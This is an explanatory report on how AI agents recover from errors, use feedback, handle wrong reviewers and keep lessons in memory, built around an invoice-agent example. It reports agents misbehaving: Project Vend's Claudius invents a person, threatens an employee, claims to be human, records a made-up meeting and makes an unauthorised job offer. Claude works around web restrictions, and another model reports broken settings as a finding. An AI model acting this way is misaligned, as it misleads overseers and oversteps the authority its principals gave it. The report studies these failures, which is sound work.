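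More recent coding agents recover from most of the errors their tools report. Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, collected about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors, not far below the 2.71 in failed runs. In the successful runs, the agents recovered from 95% of their errors. Snorkel AI concludes that recovery matters more than avoiding errors.

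This is partly true by definition, since a run with a fatal error that nobody repairs can't succeed. Many of the errors, such as a command that doesn't exist or a web address that can't be found, were also hard to miss because the computer reports them. The twelve crates in the wrong quarter would produce no error message, and neither would the broken settings in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch, which the model reported as a finding.

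### Finding the cause and undoing the damage

An agent that has noticed a failure may still look for the cause in the wrong place. Kadu and Krishnan's *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* describes a common pattern in which the agent commits early to a wrong approach, gets uninformative feedback, and tries small variations until it runs out of steps. The invoice agent, for example, might search for a lost invoice under one spelling of the supplier's name after another.

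Kadu and Krishnan argue that the record of failed steps often contains the information the agent needs. Their system makes small improvements every three steps and switches to a slower diagnosis of the cause of the failure when progress stalls for five steps in a row. In *Debugging the Debuggers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues do something similar for programming agents after a failed run. Their system sorts the run's technical records into evidence, uses it to diagnose the failure, and turns the diagnosis into limited guidance for the next attempt.

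These designs may be compatible with Letta's finding that a full history makes recovery worse. Letta gave its models the raw list of actions or a summary of it, neither of which included the reason the attempt had failed. A diagnosis could help even where a list of mistaken actions distracts the model, but only if the diagnosis is correct.

An agent also needs to know everything it has changed to undo the damage. The software company WSO2 gives the example of an agent that fails halfway through booking a trip, leaving some hotels or flights booked. The agent may have lost track of what it did, especially in a long context. WSO2 proposes having the harness log every action as the agent works. If the job fails, ordinary software takes over and first retries the failed step.

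A log would help the invoice agent too, because it would show that the crates already have an entry in April. Some actions can't be reversed, though. The agent can delete a ledger entry, but it can't recall a payment reminder that a supplier has already read. It can only send an apology, which gives the supplier a second message to make sense of.

### Shops run by agents

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, studies what happens to mistakes over longer periods by having agents run vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current simulation, in which an agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, over many millions of tokens. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, and some deliveries are late. The main score is an average over five runs.

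Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a simulation with competing vending machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An agent has to cope with setbacks to stay in business, but its final balance doesn't show which of its own mistakes it repaired, and an average can hide a run that went badly wrong.

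More detailed accounts come from real machines. Andon Labs had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop at a loss in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers by chat and kept notes, since the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

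Some of the agent's mistakes continued because nothing alerted it to them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also sold metal cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, without looking up what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of these cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

One mistake led to several others. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver products. After staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's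 security team.

Claudius stopped claiming to be human only after noticing that the date was April Fool's Day. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. Claudius went back to normal work, but it had written down a false explanation for its mistake. An agent that relied on those notes later would have one more invented event to explain. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or exactly how it ended.

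In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be a procedure that required Claudius to check both price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. The quoted prices were higher and the waits longer, but they were more realistic. The inventory system was also changed to always show what Claudius had paid for each item, so it could see when a price would mean a loss.

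These changes prevented mistakes or made them easier to detect. They are weaker evidence that Claudius got better at recovering from mistakes, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed in the same period.

A second agent was less useful as a check. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. Some nights they also drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence", until people changed their instructions.

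When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January, neither of the two agents noticed that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Cash, one of the agents, praised the idea and worked out terms, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them about the law. A second agent's approval adds no protection if both agents lack the same fact. The critic used for the Remote Labor Index had an easier job because it could compare a finished deliverable with a written brief.

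### When to stop or ask

Sometimes the agent knows what to repair but isn't allowed to make the change. Suppose the accountant has closed March in the accounting software, so that changing an entry requires her permission. The invoice agent has found the wrong date and could correct it in seconds, but it should ask her before changing the entry.

Agents may handle refusals badly because persistence is so often useful to them. When a command fails because a program is missing, a good agent finds another way to do the job. A refusal can look much like this kind of fault, but it means somebody decided that the agent shouldn't proceed. Training that rewards finished tasks may lead an agent to treat both as obstacles to get around.

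Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how common the behaviour is. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such cases.

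A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents from cybersecurity tests. It found that the models never pursued a goal other than solving the exercises, and that in some cases they tried to stop. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' aims, but it is little comfort to the owner of a system that an agent enters without permission.

Where nobody has forbidden the repair and the agent is merely unsure, the decision depends on what a question costs. Let p be the chance that the repair is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of interrupting somebody. The agent should ask when

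pL > c

If a wrong entry would cost the firm $300 to fix and a question takes up $5 of the manager's time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above one in sixty. The agent needs a good estimate of that chance to apply the rule, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had not become better at telling which of their answers on GAIA were wrong. The rule doesn't cover the closed quarter, because the accountant has already decided that nobody may change it without her.

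An employer can build the stop into the harness instead. In Project Vend's second phase, Claudius had no access to a payment system. This block didn't depend on Claudius recognising the limits of its authority, but it meant that a person had to approve every order, including routine ones. Nothing blocked Claudius from making job offers, though. After reports of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It backed off when another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

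## How agents revise work after being told it is wrong

Claudius withdrew its job offer after one sentence from an employee, because the sentence included the reason. Reviewers often give less information. Suppose the invoice agent has entered sixty invoices, each with a supplier, an amount, an account and a date, and one of these 240 details is wrong.

If the accountant says only that the result is wrong, the agent has to search 240 details for the error and then work out the right value. A hint about the kind of fault, such as "check the dates", narrows the search to 60. If she writes a full correction, saying that the twelve crates arrived on 28 March and belong in the March figures, the agent only has to change that entry and leave the other 239 details alone.

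### What each kind of feedback is worth

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared all three kinds. They planted errors in good answers to hard questions, many of them about programming and maths. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts might be changed so that it deletes every account. They then asked two models to improve the answers. The table gives the share of errors each model fixed.

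| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash found most of the errors without help, so giving it the full correction added only nine points. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gained 32 points but still left nearly one in five errors unfixed, even when told how to fix them.

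An AI reviewer may not rate an answer higher after feedback has corrected it. When Gemini 3 Flash needed feedback to fix an error, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time. An employer who relies on a model to judge revisions could therefore reject good corrections.

A careful expert could find most of these planted errors by rereading. Feedback should matter more when the agent can't know the standard, as with a house rule. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that require a model to apply specialist knowledge from a brief. Each model had up to five attempts, and the researchers measured how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later one. Models that started afresh met 36.5% of these requirements, those given only a verdict met 34.4%, and those given comments from an AI critic that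 had not seen the grading criteria met 36.8%. When the critic had the criteria, models met 73.8%.

Telling an agent that its work is wrong helps more if the agent can find out why on its own. On programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when it was told its code had failed than when it started over each time. The same feedback changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. The invoice agent could use such feedback similarly if it compared the ledger with the stock count without being prompted.

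Models often improve just by trying again, so it is important to compare feedback with a fresh attempt. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave openly available models ten attempts at hard maths problems. Scores rose by 20.7 points without feedback, by 24.7 when the models wrote their own feedback, and by 36.9 with the best teacher for each model. More than half of the 36.9-point gain would therefore have come without a teacher.

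Cupiał and colleagues also had thirteen models take turns as student and teacher. Across four kinds of problem, differences between students explained 77% to 97% of the variation in how much the students improved, while differences between teachers explained only 1% to 12%. This suggests that an employer whose agent revises badly should try another model before trying to write better feedback. But these teachers didn't have the answers, whereas a manager usually knows her own rules.

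### Two submissions in the Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* tests revision on longer professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments, or levels, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. Later levels reuse files and findings from earlier ones. In one task, a company's chip contains an old version of an open-source processor. The agent works out what an upgrade would involve, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts newer fixes to the old design, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice about defects in chips that customers already own.

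An AI grader checks each submission against a list that averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. The agent passes only if it satisfies every item. Seventeen combinations of model and harness each took the exam twice. In one run, each had one submission per level. In the other, an agent that failed received a hint and could submit once more. The hint named the checklist category where the work fell short, but did not give the item or the answer.

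Across the 17 combinations, the share of levels passed rose by a median of 5.3 points. The table shows the best performer and five others.

| Model (harness) | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, two submissions with a hint | Whole ladders completed, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 42.2% | 47.7% | 24, then 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 27.0% | 40.2% | 8, then 23 |
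| GPT-5.6-Sol (Codex) | 27.8% | 33.2% | 14, then 21 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Hermes-Agent) | 25.7% | 26.7% | 3, then 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Hermes-Agent) | 21.8% | 27.3% | 5, then 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (OpenClaw) | 11.3% | 10.0% | 4, then 4 |

Sonnet 5 gained the most, but its run with hints cost $506 and passed fewer levels than Opus 5's $411 run without hints. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved in one harness and got worse in another, the only one of the 17 combinations that got worse. The exam did not include Anthropic's Fable models or GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

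The gains don't measure the value of the hint alone, because it came with a second try. On the 120 first levels, which every agent attempts, Opus 5 failed 25 with one submission and 17 with two, about a third fewer. In Yen and colleagues' tests, models repaired about the same share of missed requirements with no feedback, though the tasks were different. Separating the effect of the hint from that of the second try would take a third run, in which agents could submit again after getting a verdict but no hint.

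The ladders also magnify small differences between agents, because an agent that fails a level never attempts the ones above it, and the exam counts those as failed too. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each level it reaches would pass 39% of all levels and complete 17% of the ladders. At 75%, it would pass 46% and complete 24%.

Chance probably also accounts for some of the differences. A second submission can't by itself make an agent pass fewer first levels, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro passed one fewer in both harnesses. Either its work varied between runs or something it had saved from earlier tasks misled it. Grading errors add to the noise. The grader agreed with people on 96.9% of checklist items, but a level has 27 items on average. If the errors were independent, more than half of levels would contain at least one error, and a single wrong mark can cause good work to fail.

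Agents could keep notes from one task to the next in both runs, and no combination repeated the exam with its memory cleared before each task. The results therefore show how well agents do with a hint and another try, but not whether the notes made them better at later tasks.

### When good feedback doesn't work

The exam's hints were vague, so some agents may have failed because they still didn't know what to change. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models much more detailed feedback. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questions in maths, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model, which had the right answer and sometimes a worked solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Each model could try a question up to ten times.

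Jiang and colleagues compared the models' scores with what they would have scored had they used all the feedback correctly. The models levelled off below that mark, usually after two to four tries. Even the best fell 15% to 25% short on AIME, a maths competition, and 3% to 8% short on graduate-level science questions. AIME has only 30 questions, so the gap there is a handful of problems. Detailed feedback still helped much more than telling a model only that its answers were wrong. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, compared with 46.7% without it.

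Most of the remaining failures were not due to bad explanations. On four of the tests, Claude 3.7 had received clear, accurate feedback but not used it on between 63% and 100% of the questions it never solved. In multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though they could have reached the right answer by crossing off one option at a time.

Jiang and colleagues ruled out several possible causes. Models were no more likely to persist in an error when they had been confident in their first answer, when the subject was familiar from training, or when the problem needed more steps. Impossible questions were not the cause either, since different models got stuck on different ones. Making the output more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but scores still fell short.

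*Feedback Friction* does not identify the cause, but a later experiment suggests part of it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models become more likely to issue a command after they have seen it fail. In 19% of cases, they repeated the failed command exactly, although they would never have chosen it before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the context, regardless of the error message. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in running totals. The problem may mainly affect weaker models. In Yen and colleagues' programming tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the rejected code, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

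Newer models make good use of detailed feedback. *RefineBench* (2025), a test with 1,000 problems, found that most models improved substantially with guidance and very little without it. In Yen and colleagues' 30 specialist tasks, Opus 4.7 never met every requirement on its first attempt, but it did so on half the tasks within five attempts.

Yen and colleagues had a model classify 842 revisions by several models, and it found that 44% addressed all the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. In one test, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs that was supposed to decline other topics. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and it answered. After being told it should have declined, it kept its argument and changed only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to painting commissions.

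Revisions that addressed every comment often still failed because they broke something that had been right. Correcting one entry in the ledger could likewise break any of the other 239 details, and the risk grows with the number of requirements. An accountant who checks only the entry she complained about would miss the new error.

Developers can train models to use feedback better. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models failed to solve many hard problems even after several rounds of teaching. They then trained the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations in which a teacher with access to the solution commented on each failed attempt. After this training, Flash did almost as well on difficult maths as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on maths also helped with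 programming and puzzles. The same model could be both teacher and student, because the teacher's advantage came from having the solution. An employer's records of old mistakes and accepted corrections might provide similar training material, though office work is harder to mark than maths.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A manager may also have to correct an agent because her first instruction was incomplete. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user starts by asking how long it will be before the boy is ready and mentions the melting last.

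The 15 models averaged 90% when they got the complete instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces over multiple turns, although they had the same information by the end. Splitting the instruction over just two turns was enough to lower the scores. Laban and Hayashi compared each model's best and worst conversations about the same task. When the instruction came in pieces, the best conversations were only slightly worse, but the gap between best and worst grew a lot. So the models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably.

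Laban and Hayashi attribute this to long answers, trying to solve the whole problem early, guessing missing details, and relying too much on previous attempts. The invoice agent could make the same mistake by assuming on the first day that every purchase is recorded by invoice date and building the quarter's figures on that assumption. When the manager later mentions consignment goods, the agent may correct one entry but not the totals that depend on it.

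*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer. Most still did worse when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy. For some search methods, combining the pieces into a single request eliminated the loss. A manager can do the same by restating the whole task in a new session instead of adding another correction to the old one.

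Revising finished work can also break parts that were correct. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six mostly older models over eight rounds of requests about the same program. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it. Programmers can catch such losses by rerunning every old test after each change. An accounts department would need an equivalent check on the whole ledger.

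The harness also affects how well corrections build on one another. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts and comments with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on medical questions and by 6 to 7 points on two other tests, but hardly changed on programming. In Letta's test, full histories made recovery worse, but they contained no reviewer's comments, which a summary can lose.

### When the reviewer is wrong

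Jiang, Klissarov, Yen and their colleagues gave feedback only after an attempt had failed, so a model that believed every objection would have done well in their experiments. Real reviewers sometimes object to correct work, and models tend to accept these objections too, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

Let q be the chance that an entry is right, a the share of wrong entries that the reviewer objects to, and b the share of right entries that she objects to by mistake. The chance that an objection is justified is

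(1 − q)a / ((1 − q)a + qb)

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of an agent's wrong entries and objects to 2% of its right ones. If the agent gets 95% of entries right, 70% of her objections are justified. If it improves to 99%, only 31% are, even though she is just as careful. A better agent therefore has more reason to check an objection before acting on it.

Current models differ widely in how often they abandon a correct answer when told it is wrong. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a simulated student insists that a correct solution to an engineering problem is wrong. Commercial models rejected the correct solution to 12.4% of the problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 1.6% of cases and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.5%. A model's skill at solving the problems only partly predicted how firmly it would defend the correct solution.

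Models can change their answers even when a reviewer gives no reason. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers. When users asserted something false, models abandoned 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgements.

Whether a vague challenge helps seems to depend on what the model can recheck. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that on short factual questions, such challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones and did not fix answers that were already wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a challenge can lead to real corrections if the model has enough room to reason before it replies. A model can find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but thinking for longer may not help if it has misremembered a name.

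Wrong feedback does more harm when it comes with bad reasons than when it comes with none. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a wrong suggestion lowered performance by 34% on average when it came with plausible but faulty working, compared with 11% and 7% when it was presented in two other ways. The faulty working came from other models' mistakes, so an AI manager like Seymour Cash could easily produce similar arguments.

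Models also have trouble continuing to withhold an answer when none is good enough yet. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) tested this in medical conversations where a user kept making wrong suggestions. Larger models were fairly good at keeping a correct answer, but much worse at continuing to decline when none of the options was right. A bookkeeping agent needs to keep declining whenever a delivery note is missing and somebody proposes a date to get the entry finished.

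The invoice agent should treat the accountant's corrections about policy differently from her corrections about facts. If she says that consignment goods are recorded by delivery date, the agent should accept this, because the firm sets its own policy. If she says that the crates arrived on 9 April, she may have read that date from the invoice, so the agent should show her the delivery note before changing the entry.

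## Keeping lessons in the context and in written notes

Suppose the agent has accepted the accountant's correction and now books consignment goods by delivery date. The correction did not change the model's weights, so the rule has to be in the model's context again when the next consignment invoice arrives. There are four ways to keep it there or bring it back, and each loses something. The accountant's own words can stay in the context, a summary can include the rule when the context fills up, the agent can write the rule in a note, or a search can retrieve the old invoice and its correction as a past case.

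### What gets lost on the way

Keeping the whole conversation loses no information at first. The model reads the rule exactly as the accountant put it, next to the invoice that prompted it, and nobody has to guess which details will matter. But each new invoice makes the conversation longer and the rule a smaller part of it. The agent's earlier mistakes also stay in the context and can lead to new ones. Froger and colleagues' programming agents did worse with a very long history.

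When the context is nearly full, the harness replaces older text with a summary, which engineers call compaction. The model writes this summary before it receives the next tasks, so it may leave out something they require. For example, "Entered the March invoices and corrected one date" accurately summarizes an afternoon's work but omits the rule behind the correction. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped instructions about how to behave. Losses compound because each new summary replaces the last. If each summary keeps 90% of the rules, only about 35% remain after ten summaries. The loss will probably be greater for rules that come up once a quarter than for rules that come up every day.

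Compaction doesn't affect notes, because the harness stores them outside the context. A longer kind of note, often called a skill file, sets out a whole procedure, sometimes with a small program for the agent to run. The harness loads it only for the work it covers. A note usually leaves out the case that led to the rule. An agent that reads "Use the delivery date for consignment goods" in a later session can't tell whether the accountant also meant goods that the firm sends back. If the agent misunderstood her when it wrote the note, the note contains the same mistake, and the later session doesn't include her original words, which would reveal it.

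Storing past cases preserves that detail. The store might hold the invoice for the twelve crates, the wrong entry and the accountant's correction. When a new invoice arrives, a search adds the most similar cases to the context. The model can't use the lesson if the search misses the case. Even if the search finds it, the model has to work out which feature mattered. The crates might have been recorded under March because they were on consignment, because of who supplied them, or because the quarter was about to close.

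Claude Code and ChatGPT both combine several of these methods. In both, a model writes much of the memory it later reads, so if the model is bad at picking out what matters, its memory will be bad too.

### Continual Learning Bench

To measure how much memory helps, researchers need tasks in which earlier work is useful later. Most benchmarks consist of unrelated tasks, so a strong model can do well on them without remembering anything. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) instead uses six series of related tasks. The tasks in each series share a hidden structure that no model could know from training but that an agent can discover as it works. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that remembering earlier ones should help.

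In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 trial queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher the fewer it uses. To count the verified purchases of electronics, an agent new to the database needs two or three queries to find the right table and column, while one that remembers them from earlier questions needs one.

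After question 20 the database changes. Electronics get a second price column with updated prices, while the old column stays. One table gets a new name, and the dates in another move to new columns. Some of what the agent has learned is now wrong, but nobody tells it which parts.

The other series cover very different work:

- In 19 bug fixes from two software projects, an agent can learn where the important code is.
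- A furniture retailer needs sales forecasts for three shops, but each year the agent sees the records of only one.
- In 90 radio scans, the agent maps which channels are in use, although some transmitters are silent for long periods.
- Five studies of a fictional disease use different names for the same measurements, and the agent has to combine them to estimate survival.
- In 120 hands of poker, the agent faces opponents with fixed habits, and the opponent changes four times.

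Like Tan and colleagues, Asawa and colleagues compare each system's score with what it scores when it starts every task fresh. They then calculate how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

normalised gain = (score with experience − fresh score) / (maximum score − fresh score)

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1. Its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. An agent that goes from 0.90 to 0.925 also has a gain of 25%, because it could improve by at most 0.10.

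The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation in its context and no other memory, had an average gain of 25.4% across the six series. Calculated from the published scores, the gain was 71% in the sales forecasts, between 23% and 25% in the database, radio and programming tasks, 7% in the disease studies and 3% at poker. The sales forecasts raised the average above the gain in each of the other five series.

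### Why plain context did well

The table shows the average gain for the two models that Asawa and colleagues tried with several kinds of memory.

| Memory | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | not tested |
| Codex or Claude Code, which summarise long sessions | 14.6% | 23.9% |
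| ACE, which updates a playbook after each task | 8.6% | not tested |
| A notepad that the model keeps up to date | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE and the notepad with GPT-5.4, but Mem0 did just as well as plain context, and Claude Code fell short by less than the margin of error. ACE was also the most expensive system, at about $63 for a full run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with plain context.

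One reason is probably that the series are short. The longest has 120 short poker hands, and most have no more than a few dozen tasks. When nearly everything fits in the context, an agent that summarises or selects from it loses information without gaining much. The whole conversation would no longer fit after a year of invoices, and the comparison might come out differently. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can last longer than their test.

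Written notes also did much worse in some series than in others. Poker accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference between the notepad and plain context for Sonnet 4.6, and the disease studies account for about the same share for GPT-5.4. In the sales forecasts, Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the notepad than with plain context.

The notes made Sonnet 4.6 worse at poker. It won 317 big blinds (a big blind is the minimum bet) when it started every hand fresh, but only 115 with its notepad. A likely explanation is that the model kept applying notes about one opponent to the next. Bluffing works against one opponent, which folds unless it has strong cards, but is pointless against another, which calls every bet. An agent with a note that a customer always pays late could make the same mistake after the customer hires a new bookkeeper.

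### Old beliefs and overreactions

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents stick to an early wrong belief even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The database example shows how this can happen. After the change, a query that uses the old price column still runs and returns a plausible number, so no error message prompts the agent to check the column. If the agent then learns that its answer is wrong, the mistake could be anywhere in the query, and the old column has worked for twenty questions. The agent's context or notes contain plenty of evidence for the old column and none for the new one.

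Agents also made the opposite mistake of letting the latest result outweigh everything before it. In the sales forecasts, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. Its score went from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated demand, and its next forecast rose from 321 in the first year to 580 in the fifth. A person who had followed New York sales for eight years would be unlikely to change their mind so much over one result.

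In another case, the agent had the information but failed to use it. By the fifteenth disease study, it had seen data on memory tests, blood proteins and education in earlier studies. The new study had not recorded these measures, so the agent needed the earlier data for 28 of the 36 patient groups. But it decided that those 28 groups belonged to "a different study schema", gave them all the same survival estimates, and scored almost nothing.

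To separate these problems, Asawa and colleagues looked at the first task after each change, when an agent has only its older experience to go on. GPT-5.4 with plain context gained almost nothing on these tasks, and nearly all its improvement came after it had experience of the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried over more from before the change but adapted less well afterwards.

These results are for models from the first half of 2026. In late November, the test's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the original twelve systems, with a slightly different top gain of 24.1%. It had no results for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any of Anthropic's Fable models, so nobody has published how much better they would do.

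### Getting the same task again

Offices already give feedback in the form of verdicts and corrections, and Tablan and colleagues measured how much an agent can learn from each. Their agents worked in a simulated bank, where each of 97 tasks was a conversation with a customer played by another model. Each agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to the customer's records. It went through the full set of tasks four times.

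One agent had no memory. A second was told after each conversation whether its result was right or wrong, and wrote a rule to its memory. A third also received, after each failure, a correction listing every action it should have taken. With Mistral Large, an openly available model, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with right-or-wrong feedback (a 1.6-fold increase) and 17.0% with corrections (2.6-fold). Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with corrections, also a 1.6-fold increase. Tablan and colleagues did not test it with right-or-wrong feedback alone.

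These averages include the first attempt at each task, before the agent could have learned anything about it. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, and Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Mistral still failed 74 tasks on the fourth attempt, although it had received the full solution after each failure. The simulated customer doesn't say the same things every time, so the agent has to recognise the situation, find the rule that applies and carry it out correctly. The tasks are also hard. In earlier tests, the best models solved only about 40% of them even with the essential policy documents already in their context.

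The study mostly tests retention, because agents repeated the same tasks. Its evidence on transfer to new tasks is weak, and what there is suggests little or no transfer. By the time an agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory held lessons from most of the earlier ones, so agents with memory should have done better on first attempts if those lessons had helped. Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt with memory and 22 without, but that difference could easily be chance, and Mistral's result was similar. Tablan and colleagues think lessons didn't transfer because each task depends on its own rule. Retention alone would still be useful in an accounts department, where many jobs recur in nearly the same form.

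Many researchers measure reliability with pass^k, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds on all k attempts, so it misses this kind of learning. An agent that fails a task, learns from it and then succeeds three times gets no credit under pass^4. Accordingly, Mistral's pass^4 was 3.1% in all three conditions. Tablan and colleagues also report how often a success was followed by another success on the next attempt, which was 88% with verdicts and 65% with corrections. The agent with only verdicts may have repeated its solutions more dependably because it could save only those it had found by itself. However, it had far fewer solutions, and the size of the difference between the two rates is very uncertain.

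Notes also worked for a model that hadn't written them. Mistral succeeded 28.9% of the time with the rules Sonnet 5 had saved, compared with 17.0% with its own. Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's rules. A firm that replaces its model could therefore keep much of the value of its notes, at least for tasks the old model has already encountered.

The feedback in the study was always correct. A manager's feedback would be less complete than a list of every correct action, and some of it would be wrong. Each condition also ran only once. Tablan and colleagues sell the memory system, but they have released their data and software, so others can check the results.

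### Lessons for new tasks

*CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, provides some older evidence for transfer. Its agent worked in a simulated world on tasks such as growing a plant, and kept written lessons from one attempt to the next while its weights stayed fixed. On a new task, lessons from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score by 13 points, and further attempts with updated notes added another 7. On a familiar task in new surroundings, the first-attempt gain was 4 points, and further attempts added another 17. The tasks all took place in one small world with the same laws of nature, which makes transfer easier than in the bank.

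A lesson can also do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave agents several kinds of programming repairs over 12 rounds. Their system tested each proposed lesson by running code, filed it under the kind of task it came from, and retrieved it only for that kind. In one comparison, with the same lessons stored, this raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further series, an agent that applied every lesson everywhere did slightly worse on average than one that never updated its memory. The system scored 0.063 higher than the first and 0.055 higher than the second.

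Sorting lessons by kind of work would help the invoice agent avoid applying a rule about supplier invoices to payroll, but it could also hide a lesson the agent needs. The rule about consignment goods, for example, matters when the agent enters invoices, checks a stock count or prepares the quarterly tax return. Somebody has to decide how widely each rule applies, and the note's author may not know.

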